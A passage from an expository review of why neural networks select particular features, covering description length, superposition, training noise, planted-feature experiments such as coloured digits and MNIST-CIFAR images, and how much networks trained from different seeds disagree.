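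An obvious objection is that the bias towards simple functions may come from optimisation. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that finding this bias in random networks does not show how much of it survives training. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) looks for the cause in the optimiser. After fitting the data, some variants of SGD move towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and solutions there may use simpler features. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) argues that explaining generalisation by the large volume of "generalising" solutions is either tautological or ill-defined, because whether a solution generalises depends on the test data. It treats simplicity bias as the basic fact and volume as a consequence.

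Some evidence suggests that gradient descent is not essential. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) cites experiments in which networks whose weights were found by random sampling still generalised. *Deep lifts* (2026) derives guarantees for randomly sampled networks that fit their training data, but also cites work on matrix factorisation in which gradient methods do better than sampling.

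Even if volume explains why networks generalise, it may not explain which features they select. Valle Pérez and colleagues wanted to know why networks generalise at all, so they set aside differences of a few percent between optimisers. But two feature subsets can differ by only a few percent, as with "answer A" and "answer B" in the first section. Volume could rule out very complicated functions while the optimiser still determines which of two reasonable features the network selects.

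### Description length

A network that selects one feature from a thousand examples may select another from a million. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as compression. Imagine a sender who has to transmit the labels of N pictures to a receiver who already has the pictures. The sender can first transmit a model that predicts the labels, and then whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct its predictions. The best model p minimises

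L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label. The sender pays for the model once and for the corrections on every picture, so a complex but accurate model becomes worthwhile as N grows. It overtakes a simpler model at

N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

Suppose the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is 5 or more, and the digit's colour matches the label in 75% of the pictures. A receiver who knows only the colour needs another 0.81 bits per label, while one who can read the digit needs none. If the colour rule takes 20 bits to describe and a digit reader takes 2,000, the two total description lengths are equal at 1,980/0.81, or about 2,440 pictures. With fewer pictures, the best compressor uses colour. If colour matched the label 90% of the time, the receiver who knows only the colour would need just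 0.47 more bits per label, and the crossover would move to about 4,220 pictures.

More data can also make the choice worse. Suppose that 15% of the labels are wrong, so that reading the digit still leaves 0.61 bits per label, and that red stands for the larger digits in half of the pictures and green in the other half, so that colour alone predicts nothing. Each picture carries one of 100 watermarks, which reveals which colour stands for the larger digits in that picture. A model that memorises the watermarks can predict every label, including the wrong ones. The digit reader beats guessing, which leaves one bit per label, from about 5,130 pictures. If the watermark model takes 8,000 bits, it beats the digit reader from about 9,840 pictures. A network trained on 8,000 pictures would then read the digits, while one trained on 50,000 would use the watermarks and fail on pictures with new watermarks.

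The bit counts here are invented, but Marty and colleagues ran experiments of this design, using real handwritten digits and artificial colours and watermarks. To estimate L for a feature, they trained networks on data in which only that feature was informative, and added up the excess loss that accumulated before the networks learned it. A feature is simple by this measure if the network needs few examples to learn it. They used these estimates to predict the crossover for many versions of the task. They then trained networks on data with all the features present and found the training set size at which the networks' main feature changed. To identify the main feature, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test pictures and measured the drop in accuracy. The predicted and observed crossovers correlated at 0.976.

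That is good evidence that a network's choice between competing features depends largely on how quickly it learns each one separately and how well each predicts the label. It does not explain why a given feature is easy for a given network to learn. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

Around the crossover, the networks shifted gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network in this range can use a mixture of both features. But they averaged their measurements over three to ten runs at each size, and the average would look much the same if some runs had selected colour and others the digit.

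### Limited capacity

So far the networks have had room for every feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what happens when they do not. Their model has to compress n features into m < n numbers and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature xᵢ is zero some or most of the time, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an assigned importance Iᵢ, and the loss is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². Without the ReLU, the model keeps only the m most important features, but with it the model can also store more than m at once, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Features stored this way interfere with each other somewhat.

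The smallest case has two features and a single number to store them in. Suppose each feature is active with probability q, the first has importance 1 and the second has importance I. With simple choices for b, the losses are:

| What the model stores | Loss | q = 0.9, I = 0.5 | q = 0.1, I = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first feature | I(q/3 − q²/4) | 0.049 | 0.015 |
| Only the second feature | q/3 − q²/4 | 0.098 | 0.031 |
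| Both, with opposite signs | q²(1 + I)/6 | 0.203 | 0.0025 |

Storing both features fails only when both are active at once, which happens in 81% of cases if q = 0.9 but in 1% if q = 0.1. It is therefore best to keep only the more important feature when the features are usually active, and both when they are sparse. If the two are equally important and usually active, the first two rows tie, and the data give no reason to prefer either feature.

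Larger models follow the same pattern. With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and two numbers to store them in, the best solution arranges the features as the corners of a pentagon. Training did not always find this solution, so Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. Their diagrams therefore show which features the best solution represents, though single runs sometimes reached a different solution.

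In this model, the experimenters set each feature's importance. A classifier has no such setting, so a feature's importance presumably depends on how much it lowers the loss. Once the network has learned one of two redundant features, the other lowers the loss very little, so limited capacity could make starvation worse.

### Noise during training

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that noise during training can change which feature the network ends up relying on. They compare a shortcut with a "core" feature, one that always gives the right label, and assume the network has already formed a separate part for each. They treat every training example as a player in a repeated game. Each example's gradient mainly strengthens either the core part or the shortcut part, and the example's payoff is how much that update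 lowers its own loss. The choice with the higher payoff becomes more common among the examples.

The payoffs depend on how far training has already strengthened the core part (w₁) and the shortcut part (w₂), and on how much an example's gradient also affects the other part (γ). Early in training the shortcut is ahead. For w₁ = 0.02, w₂ = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, their formulas give:

| The example strengthens | Update favours core | Update favours shortcut |
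|---|---|---|
| Core | 1.18 | −0.59 |
| Shortcut | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The examples all do best if every one of them strengthens the core part, but an example that does so while most others strengthen the shortcut increases its own loss. With these numbers, an example benefits from choosing the core feature only if more than 57% of the examples do the same. If each update averages over the whole data set, random changes of strategy can tip the population from core to shortcut more easily than back, and Li and colleagues prove that it ends up at the shortcut. With small random batches, some batches happen to contain mostly examples that choose the core feature. These examples then receive the highest payoff, and for large enough data sets the population ends up at the core feature.

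Both theorems hold from any starting point. In this theory, noise in the batches moves all runs in the same direction rather than making them differ, at least if training continues for long enough. Noise in the pictures has the opposite effect, because the network can memorise it to fit the examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

Li and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time. The examples' gradients separated mainly by colour after full-batch training, and mainly by digit after training with batches of 128. Test accuracy was 97.10% with full-batch training and 98.06% with batches of 128. A network that used only colour would have scored about 90%, so even the full-batch network must have correctly classified at least 71% of the pictures whose colour didn't match the label. The batch size seems to have shifted the balance between two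 features that both networks used. The theory makes a strong assumption that there are two separate parts, and it leaves out the stage at which a network first forms them.

### Predictions about seeds

The winning condition in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory allows a rough estimate of how unequal two features must be before the seed stops mattering. In their network, the weaker feature wins only if its largest initial overlap with a neuron exceeds the stronger one's by a factor of √(S₁/S₂), where S combines how often and how strongly a feature appears. For 100 neurons per class with normally distributed initial weights, this gives approximately:

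| S₁/S₂ | Chance that the weaker feature wins | Chance that two seeds choose differently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 42% | 49% |
| 2 | 7% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Unless the features are almost exactly tied, a wide network should also choose more consistently than a narrow one, because the largest of many random values varies less from one draw to the next. With 10,000 neurons per class, the chance that the network chooses the weaker feature at a ratio of 2 falls from 7% to about 0.1%.

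Limited capacity and description length also leave room for chance mainly near a tie. Under limited capacity, this happens when the features are almost equally important, and under description length, when the training set is close to the crossover size. Sampling by volume leaves more to chance. In the example with the stronger cue A, two random draws would still give different rules about half the time, mostly because "1 if either" remains common.

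Pezeshki and colleagues report results that fit this account, with accuracy varying little between runs. In one task, colour predicted the label better than the digit's shape did in training but was wrong 90% of the time in the test. Ten ordinary networks averaged 23.7% on the test, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, while a network that used only shape could have reached 75%. In another task, networks had to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men made up less than 1% of the training data. Accuracy on this group averaged 40%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points over ten runs, compared with 95% overall. All the networks apparently relied on the same shortcut, but two networks that each recognise 40% of the blond men could still recognise different ones.

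Most real classes have more than two features, some clearly dominant and others nearly equal in strength. Two networks trained from different seeds should then learn the same dominant features but different minor ones, and they should disagree mostly on inputs where the dominant features are missing or misleading.

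## Experiments with planted features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a set of photographs, so researchers can't tell how close any two are to being equally easy to learn. Many therefore plant two or more features in artificial inputs, decide how well each one predicts the label, and check which ones the trained networks use. If the theories above are right, networks with different seeds should select the same feature when one is clearly easier to learn than the rest, and different features when several are equally easy.

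### Cues that match in training and conflict in testing

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, used images of a single object on a black background. They could set the object's colour, shape, size and orientation separately, and they used three values of each. In the training images the values always matched. With only two of the cues, the design looks like this:

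| | Square | Ellipse | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | class 1 | test only | test only |
| Green | test only | class 2 | test only |
| Blue | test only | test only | class 3 |

As with the matching cues A and B in the first section, new images from the same three cells cannot show which cue a network uses. Scimeca and colleagues therefore tested the networks on all nine cells and scored the answers twice, once with colour as the correct rule and once with shape. A green square belongs to class 2 by colour and to class 1 by shape. A network that always answers by colour scores nine out of nine on colour but three out of nine on shape, because the two rules agree only in the three training cells. With all four cues there are 81 combinations, three of them in the training set, and a network that answers by colour still scores a third on each of the other cues.

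The experiments used three kinds of network: a fully connected one, a small residual network, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Each was trained ten times from different initial weights. All three scored close to 100% on colour. The fully connected networks and the transformers scored a third on every other feature, while the residual networks also responded a little to size, shape and orientation, in that order.

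The scores varied little between runs. If one network in ten had answered by shape, the average colour score would have dropped to about 93%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Networks that answer by colour give the same answers on the conflicting images, so these networks learned nearly the same function as well as the same main feature. However, a network that gave shape almost as much weight as colour would also answer by colour in every conflict, so the scores don't show how strongly the networks favoured colour.

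When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of the matched cues, the networks preferred size instead. This order of preference roughly matches the complexity of the cues, which they estimated by finding the smallest residual network that could memorise the labels for each one. Colour needed 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation.

Scimeca and colleagues also produced solutions that use the other cues, by training networks on the full set of combinations with labels for a cue such as shape. They then shifted the weights in a random direction and retrained the networks on the matched images. After a small shift, a network kept its original cue, but after larger shifts it moved towards colour. Networks that started from a colour solution returned to colour even after large shifts. Training therefore seems to reach a colour solution from almost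 any ordinary starting point, though it can also stop at other solutions.

The result was less extreme for photographs of faces, in which ethnicity, gender and age matched in training. All three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no single cue explained their perfect scores on matched faces. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. The networks could instead have combined the three known cues, since a majority vote among them would score 75% on each.

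Hermann and Lampinen had earlier found a similar order by a different method. They trained two standard image networks on artificial objects in which two properties both predicted the label perfectly, then tried to decode each property from the activations. When the two properties were colour and shape, decoders recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to decode than before training. When the properties were shape and texture, shape was easier to decode. Untrained networks showed the same order, with colour the easiest to decode and texture the hardest.

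These decoding results are weaker evidence about feature selection than those of Scimeca and colleagues, because a network can represent a property without using it. Hermann and Lampinen also kept the initial weights fixed and varied only the data split, so their image experiments cannot show whether another seed would have reversed the order.

### A digit joined to a photograph

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made the difference between the features much larger. Each of their images had a handwritten digit from MNIST in one half and a small photograph from CIFAR-10 in the other. In one class the digit was always 0 and the photograph showed a car, and in the other the digit was always 1 and the photograph showed a truck. Either half alone was enough, or nearly enough, to identify the class. A network trained on only the photographs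 reached 95.4% accuracy.

To find out which half of the image a trained network used, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. They then measured how well the network's outputs separated the two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With random photographs, all four standard architectures still scored 1.00. With random digits, they scored between 0.50 and 0.54, with a reported spread of at most 0.03. Two other pairings of digits and photographs gave the same result.

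This test can also detect a possibility that the first design left open, that a network relies mainly on the digit but also uses the photograph. If a network gave the photograph four fifths of the digit's weight, its answer would still follow the digit whenever the two conflicted. Its accuracy with random digits would therefore fall to 50%, but its scores would still separate the classes better than chance. Shah and colleagues also found that replacing the photographs left the distribution of scores practically unchanged, which indicates that the networks had selected the digit and made almost no use of the photograph.

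Shah and colleagues' other experiments used lists of 50 numbers. One number was a simple feature, in which a single cut separates the classes. The other 49 were complex features, in which the classes alternate in seven bands along the line, so that a network needs six cuts. The simple feature gave the right label at most 95% of the time, while each complex one was always right. For six sizes of network, they tried 180 combinations of training settings and kept the best. These networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, with standard deviations of at most 0.3 points, and fell to chance when they randomised the simple feature. When they removed it, networks of the same sizes learned the complex features and scored about 100%, so the simple feature had lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by about five points.

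Shah and colleagues then trained several networks separately and averaged them. They did this only with the lists of numbers, not with the joined images, and on two kinds of data:

| Features in the data | What separate runs selected | Effect of averaging |
|---|---|---|
| One simple feature, right at most 75% of the time, and many complex ones that are always right | All the simple feature | None: accuracy stayed at 75% with 3, 5 or 10 networks |
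| Fifty features, all equally complex and always right | Different features in different runs | Accuracy rose from about 75%, by roughly 15% with 5 networks and 20% with 10 |

This is close to a direct test of the two theories, and both predictions held. With unequal features, all the runs reached nearly the same function and failed on the same examples, although a perfect solution was available. With equal features, the random initial weights determined which features each network learned. The variety of features explains only part of the gain in the second row, because each network had too few training examples and overfitted, and averaging reduces that kind of error too. But direct checks also showed that the networks relied on different features.

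Ensembles help on real photographs, which suggests that the photographs contain several features that are similarly hard to learn. Shah and colleagues think that ensembles mostly combine simple, unreliable features such as colour and texture, and leave complex ones such as shape unused. Averaging the members' predictions cannot recover a feature that every member has missed, so several groups have developed training methods that encourage networks to use the neglected half of images with planted features.

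A network's starting weights can partly determine which features it uses. Shah and colleagues trained a network on complex features only, then replaced one that it did not use with the simple feature and continued training. The network began to use the simple feature but kept some of its dependence on the complex ones. When they mixed the trained weights equally with random ones before continuing, the network ended up using only the simple feature.

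### Predictivity against ease of extraction

In the experiments with noisy features, networks relied on an easier feature even though this made them less accurate. The loss of accuracy depends on how much easier the feature is, and several groups have varied both the accuracy and the ease of the features.

Hermann and Lampinen trained five-layer networks on 32-bit inputs. The first half of each input contained an easy feature, which a single layer can extract, and the second half contained a hard one, the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. When the easy feature matched it 80% of the time, the networks already relied on that feature more. If the two features err independently, they disagree on 26% of inputs, and the hard one is right in 69% of those cases. However,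 the networks had only 256 training examples, which is not many for finding two relevant bits among 16. The reported results are averages over five runs.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated the two properties more carefully. They planted two features in lists of 100 numbers: a "core" feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right at most as often. To make the shortcut easier to extract, they multiplied its part of the input by a constant, such as 64. The two features were correlated, so even the best possible classifier would use both to some degree. They therefore measured

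bias = (network's reliance on the shortcut) − (optimal classifier's reliance on it)

where reliance is +1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. They computed it from the answers to a grid of 900 inputs that covered every combination of the two features, including conflicts.

When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. One example network had a bias of 0.53, about a quarter of the distance between using only the core feature and using only the shortcut. The bias increased with depth and with nonlinear units, and was small in linear networks.

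This last result differs from that of the logistic regression in the previous section, where a feature three times as large received most of the weight. The two features there matched perfectly, so many different weights fitted the data, and the path of training determined which ones the model learned. Here both features are noisy, and the data determine the best weights for a linear model.

Hermann and colleagues found the same trade-off in images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and a residual network relied more on the colour of the larger object even when it was less predictive. They also used photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, in which the kind of bird gave the right label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds on the wrong background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier.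 Enlarging the bird, cutting patches out of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy. For the experiments on lists of numbers, they report only means over ten runs, so a mean bias near the middle could come from ten similar networks or from two groups that rely on opposite features.

Outside such constructed data, a feature's predictiveness and its ease of extraction are hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tests a measure of ease of extraction and finds that its value rises when the experimenter makes the shortcut more predictive. The measure can also miss a shortcut that a network learns after another one.

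*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) examines how far the trade-off depends on the architecture and the amount of data. All the features are parities. Each has d bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden half of them contains an odd or even number of ones. No single bit predicts the label, so the network has to find the right subset as a whole. There are 70 candidate subsets for 8 bits and 3,432 for 14, so adding bits makes a feature harder to learn. Paren adjusts a feature's predictivity by giving it the wrong value in a fixed share of the examples.

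One experiment planted two features in the data. The first had 8 bits and was right 85% of the time, and the second varied in size and predictivity. Both a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain fully connected network) and a small transformer used the more predictive feature in all cases once there were 80,000 training examples. How easily a feature could be extracted mattered mainly with less data, as the compression theory would predict.

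Another of Paren's data sets had five weak features of 2 to 6 bits, each of which predicted the label correctly 60% of the time, and one strong feature that was always right. If the weak features' errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, the MLPs and the transformers both fitted the training data almost perfectly but mostly failed to use the strong feature once it had 10 or more bits, although with 2-bit weak features they could use it at up to 12 bits. Paren then gave the networks new examples at every step, so they could not memorise anything. The MLPs improved, but the transformers often did worse and in some cases learned nothing.

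The last data set had five features, each more predictive and harder to extract than the one before. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer did far better than any MLP, and the MLPs did better with large training sets. The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and used different training settings. Still, it shows that the order of features from easiest to hardest can differ with the kind of network and the amount of data. The three architectures may have agreed on coloured shapes largely because colour is so easy to extract.

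Paren averaged each result over at least five seeds, which makes the results for parities hard to interpret. Earlier work that he cites found that networks learn parities in sudden jumps. In one of his experiments with a single 22-bit feature, transformers averaged 70% accuracy on test data. Two of five runs could have solved the task while the other three stayed at chance, or all five could have partly learned the feature. In the first case, whether a network learns the feature at all would depend on the seed.

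### Computed equally, represented unequally

Most of these studies infer which features a network uses from its answers. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that it can be misleading to infer this from how strongly the activations respond to a feature instead. They removed the competition between features by training a single network to output two features separately. The easy feature was the value of one input bit, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The networks predicted both perfectly on new inputs.

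In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the activations than the hard one did, on average over ten seeds. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

For example, suppose e and h are independent features with values of +1 or −1, and the activations are 3e along one direction and h along a perpendicular direction. The variances are 9 and 1, so e explains 90% of the total variance and h only 10%. The next layer can still recover h without error by projecting the activations onto the second direction.

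Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the networks used both features by intervening on their activations. They computed the average difference between activations with a feature present and absent, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This reversed the network's answer about that feature for every input, while its answers about the other feature changed only after extremely large shifts. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller shift.

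An analysis of only the main directions of variation would have missed the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept just the top two, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Recovering the hard feature took at least four directions. The researchers expect the same problem with sparse autoencoders, because training rewards these most for reproducing high-variance directions.

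Comparisons between networks are affected too. A common method measures how differently a network responds to each pair of inputs, then correlates these differences across two networks. Hermann and Lampinen found correlations of about 0.62 between networks trained to recognise shape and 0.41 between networks trained to recognise texture, a harder task. Lampinen and colleagues found that two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. A low similarity score is therefore poor evidence that two runs use different features, and the lower correlation for texture may not mean that networks solve hard tasks in more varied ways.

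The easiest feature to learn does not always explain the most variance in a network's activations. When plain convolutional networks and residual networks were trained to classify colour, texture and shape together, both learned colour first. Colour explained the most variance in the plain convolutional networks, but shape explained the most in the residual networks.

The imbalance can still affect which features later classifiers use. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the trained networks' activations, using a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy feature as long as both features were highly predictive.

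### What planted features cannot show

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers use partly artificial data because the field has no general and rigorous definition of a feature. The experimenter decides in advance what counts as a feature and can test only for that. The unexplained scores on faces show how quickly this becomes a problem with real photographs. Planted features also tend to differ enormously in difficulty, as a digit and a truck do, which makes agreement between seeds more likely. Such data therefore can't be used to measure how often real features are almost equally difficult.

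The long dispute over texture shows that feature preferences found in artificial images may not hold for real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks mostly classified these images by texture, whereas people classify them by shape. Networks had shown the opposite preference in Hermann and Lampinen's artificial images, favouring shape over texture. One possible reason for the difference is that texture covered more of the mixed images. Hermann and colleagues describe an experiment with such images in which the texture also filled the background. As the experimenters faded the background, the networks classified by shape more often.

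Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the method because it forces networks to choose between conflicting cues. They instead suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and measured how much performance fell each time. By this test, convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, though newer architectures or training methods reduce this reliance.

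Conflict tests and suppression tests can disagree about the same network. Suppose a photograph of a cat gives a network five units of evidence from the fur and four from the outline. If the experimenter puts an elephant's skin on the cat's outline, the network classifies the image as an elephant every time and appears to use only texture. If the experimenter removes only the fur or only the outline from an ordinary photograph, the classification remains "cat" and the network appears to depend on neither, as with the wheels and windows in the first section. Conflict tests exaggerate a small difference in weight, while suppression tests underestimate the network's reliance on redundant features. Studies may also define features differently. A short piece of contour could count as local shape in one study and as part of a texture in another.

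Burgert and colleagues also found that the order changes with the kind of image. Networks for ordinary photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. If that is right, an order that holds across seeds and architectures for one kind of image may not hold for another.

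## Repeated training compared by behaviour

Researchers cannot choose the features in natural photographs and text, but they can train the same network many times and compare the answers. The comparison shows how much the learned functions differ. On inputs where two features conflict, it also gives some idea of which feature each network uses.

### Independent runs and snapshots of one run

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared networks from separate training runs with networks taken from a single run. It used three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. The networks from a single run were snapshots saved during training and variants of the finished network, made for example by moving its weights in a random direction. Their predictions mostly matched, even when their weights were far apart. Networks that started from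 different random weights gave different predictions much more often.

A less accurate network has more opportunities to disagree, so Fort and colleagues took accuracy into account. They compared each network with a reference network and plotted its accuracy, a, on the horizontal axis. On the vertical axis they plotted d/(1 − a), the disagreement rate divided by the network's error rate. They then calculated two limits for d. The upper limit assumes that the two networks' errors are unrelated. With C classes and a reference accuracy of a*, it is

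d = a*(1 − a) + a(1 − a*) + (1 − a)(1 − a*)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

The first two terms are the inputs that only one network gets right, and the last is the inputs on which both are wrong in different ways. The lower limit describes a copy of the reference with some of its answers changed at random:

d = (C − 1)(a* − a)/(Ca* − 1)

For ten classes and a reference accuracy of 90%, the limits on the vertical axis are:

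| Accuracy of the other network | Lower limit of d/(1 − a) | Upper limit of d/(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1.89 |
| 85% | 0.38 | 1.56 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 1.39 |

A perturbed copy can differ from the reference only by becoming less accurate, and variants of a single run also had to lose accuracy to become different. Independent runs differed from the reference while being about as accurate, though they differed by less than the upper limit. This contrast was stronger on harder image sets and with more powerful networks. Fort and colleagues also took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes the networks had learned. The Jensen-Shannon divergence of the output probabilities, which is zero if all the networks give the same probabilities, was 0.384 between independent runs and 0.153 within one run.

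D'Amour and colleagues report disagreement rates for larger networks. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a bigger pretrained network. They tested both groups on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The last column below shows the upper-limit formula applied to the networks' accuracies.

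| Networks | Test images | Accuracy | Disagreement | Disagreement if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% | 42% |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% | 93% |
| BiT | ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% | 26% |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 52.0% | 25.3% | 73% |

Two ResNet-50 networks disagree three times as often on ObjectNet as on ImageNet, but much of this increase comes from their lower accuracy on ObjectNet. Their disagreement rises from 38% to 55% of the rate expected for networks with unrelated errors. The classes also matter, since the same networks disagree on 24.5% of the ImageNet photographs from classes that ObjectNet covers.

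It is unclear which part of the seed causes the differences. Fort and colleagues found that the initial weights mattered more than the order of the data, while other studies found the opposite. Summers and Dinneen (2021) reported that changing a single bit of one initial weight produced as much disagreement as changing the whole seed. Two runs on a graphics processor with the same initial weights and data order still gave slightly different networks, because the processor does not always add numbers in the same order.

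### One hundred runs of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found a much larger difference between runs. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top.

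All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, MNLI. On average, two networks gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on another 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made only from its words. This often works on MNLI, but it fails when the subject and object are swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points.

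The networks at 0% accepted every swapped pair, as they would if they relied on the shared words. The best network rejected two thirds of them, so it must have also used something else, probably word order. A general tendency to reject pairs would not explain its score, because every network accepted at least 93% of the pairs with shared words in which the second sentence does follow from the first.

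Even the best networks had not fully learned to tell who did what to whom. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", but no network rejected the inference in more than 4% of such passive pairs. All 100 runs shared this fault, though they differed widely in another. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different minima that fit the data equally well. Later work has tested this idea by studying the loss landscape of such runs.

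### Medical, speech and other applied systems

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern in systems designed for practical use. They fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed. The networks' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Some extra variation was expected because there were only 287 such photographs, but the difference remained in a test that allowed for the sample size (z = 2.47). Two of the networks also gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in reliability for the new one.

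The evidence from ten classifiers of skin conditions is weaker. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could easily explain this for three of the four types tested. The p-value for the fourth was 0.03, and four tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time by chance alone.

In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 recurrent networks to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, using five seeds for each of three designs. All the networks performed similarly on ordinary test data. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that are not directly relevant to the diagnosis. A network that used only the patient's physiology should have changed its predictions little. All the networks got worse, but by different amounts. Two networks of the same design changed many of their decisions,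 mostly for different patients or at different times.

D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to score how similar two sentences are, using five pretraining runs and 20 fine-tuning runs from each. They tested whether each network scored "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. For each network, they correlated the resulting gender gaps with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and was only weakly related to the network's accuracy on the task. In a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Networks from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, so the pretraining seed also affected the correlation.

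In a more recent example from speech recognition, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a model with two billion parameters to 460 hours of recordings, using six seeds. The runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on new recordings from the same source. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on the original source had the highest. Training on 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the effect of the seed but did not eliminate it. All runs started from identical weights, so the differences came from later randomness, such as the order of the recordings.

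### How much of the spread is noise in the test

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) argues that much of the reported variation between runs reflects little difference in the networks' quality. A test set is finite, so two equally good networks can score differently because they happen to fail on different examples.

Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same settings and different seeds. Their accuracies averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 points. When he split the test set in half, the quarter of the networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their lead was almost entirely luck.

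To measure the real differences, Jordan estimated how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of test examples. For each of the n test examples, let εᵢ be the share of runs that get it wrong. If a network's errors on different examples were independent, the variance of its test error would be

V₀ = (1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Any variance beyond this means that some runs tend to fail on many examples together. The estimate of the real variance is therefore

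σ² = n/(n − 1) · (V − V₀)

where V is the observed variance. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points and independent errors would give 0.145, which leaves a real standard deviation of about 0.033.

Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. Variances add, but standard deviations do not, so the noise column here is the square root of the difference between the two variances:

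| Model | Observed standard deviation | Due to test-set noise | Estimated real standard deviation | Real share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.77 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 0.83 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

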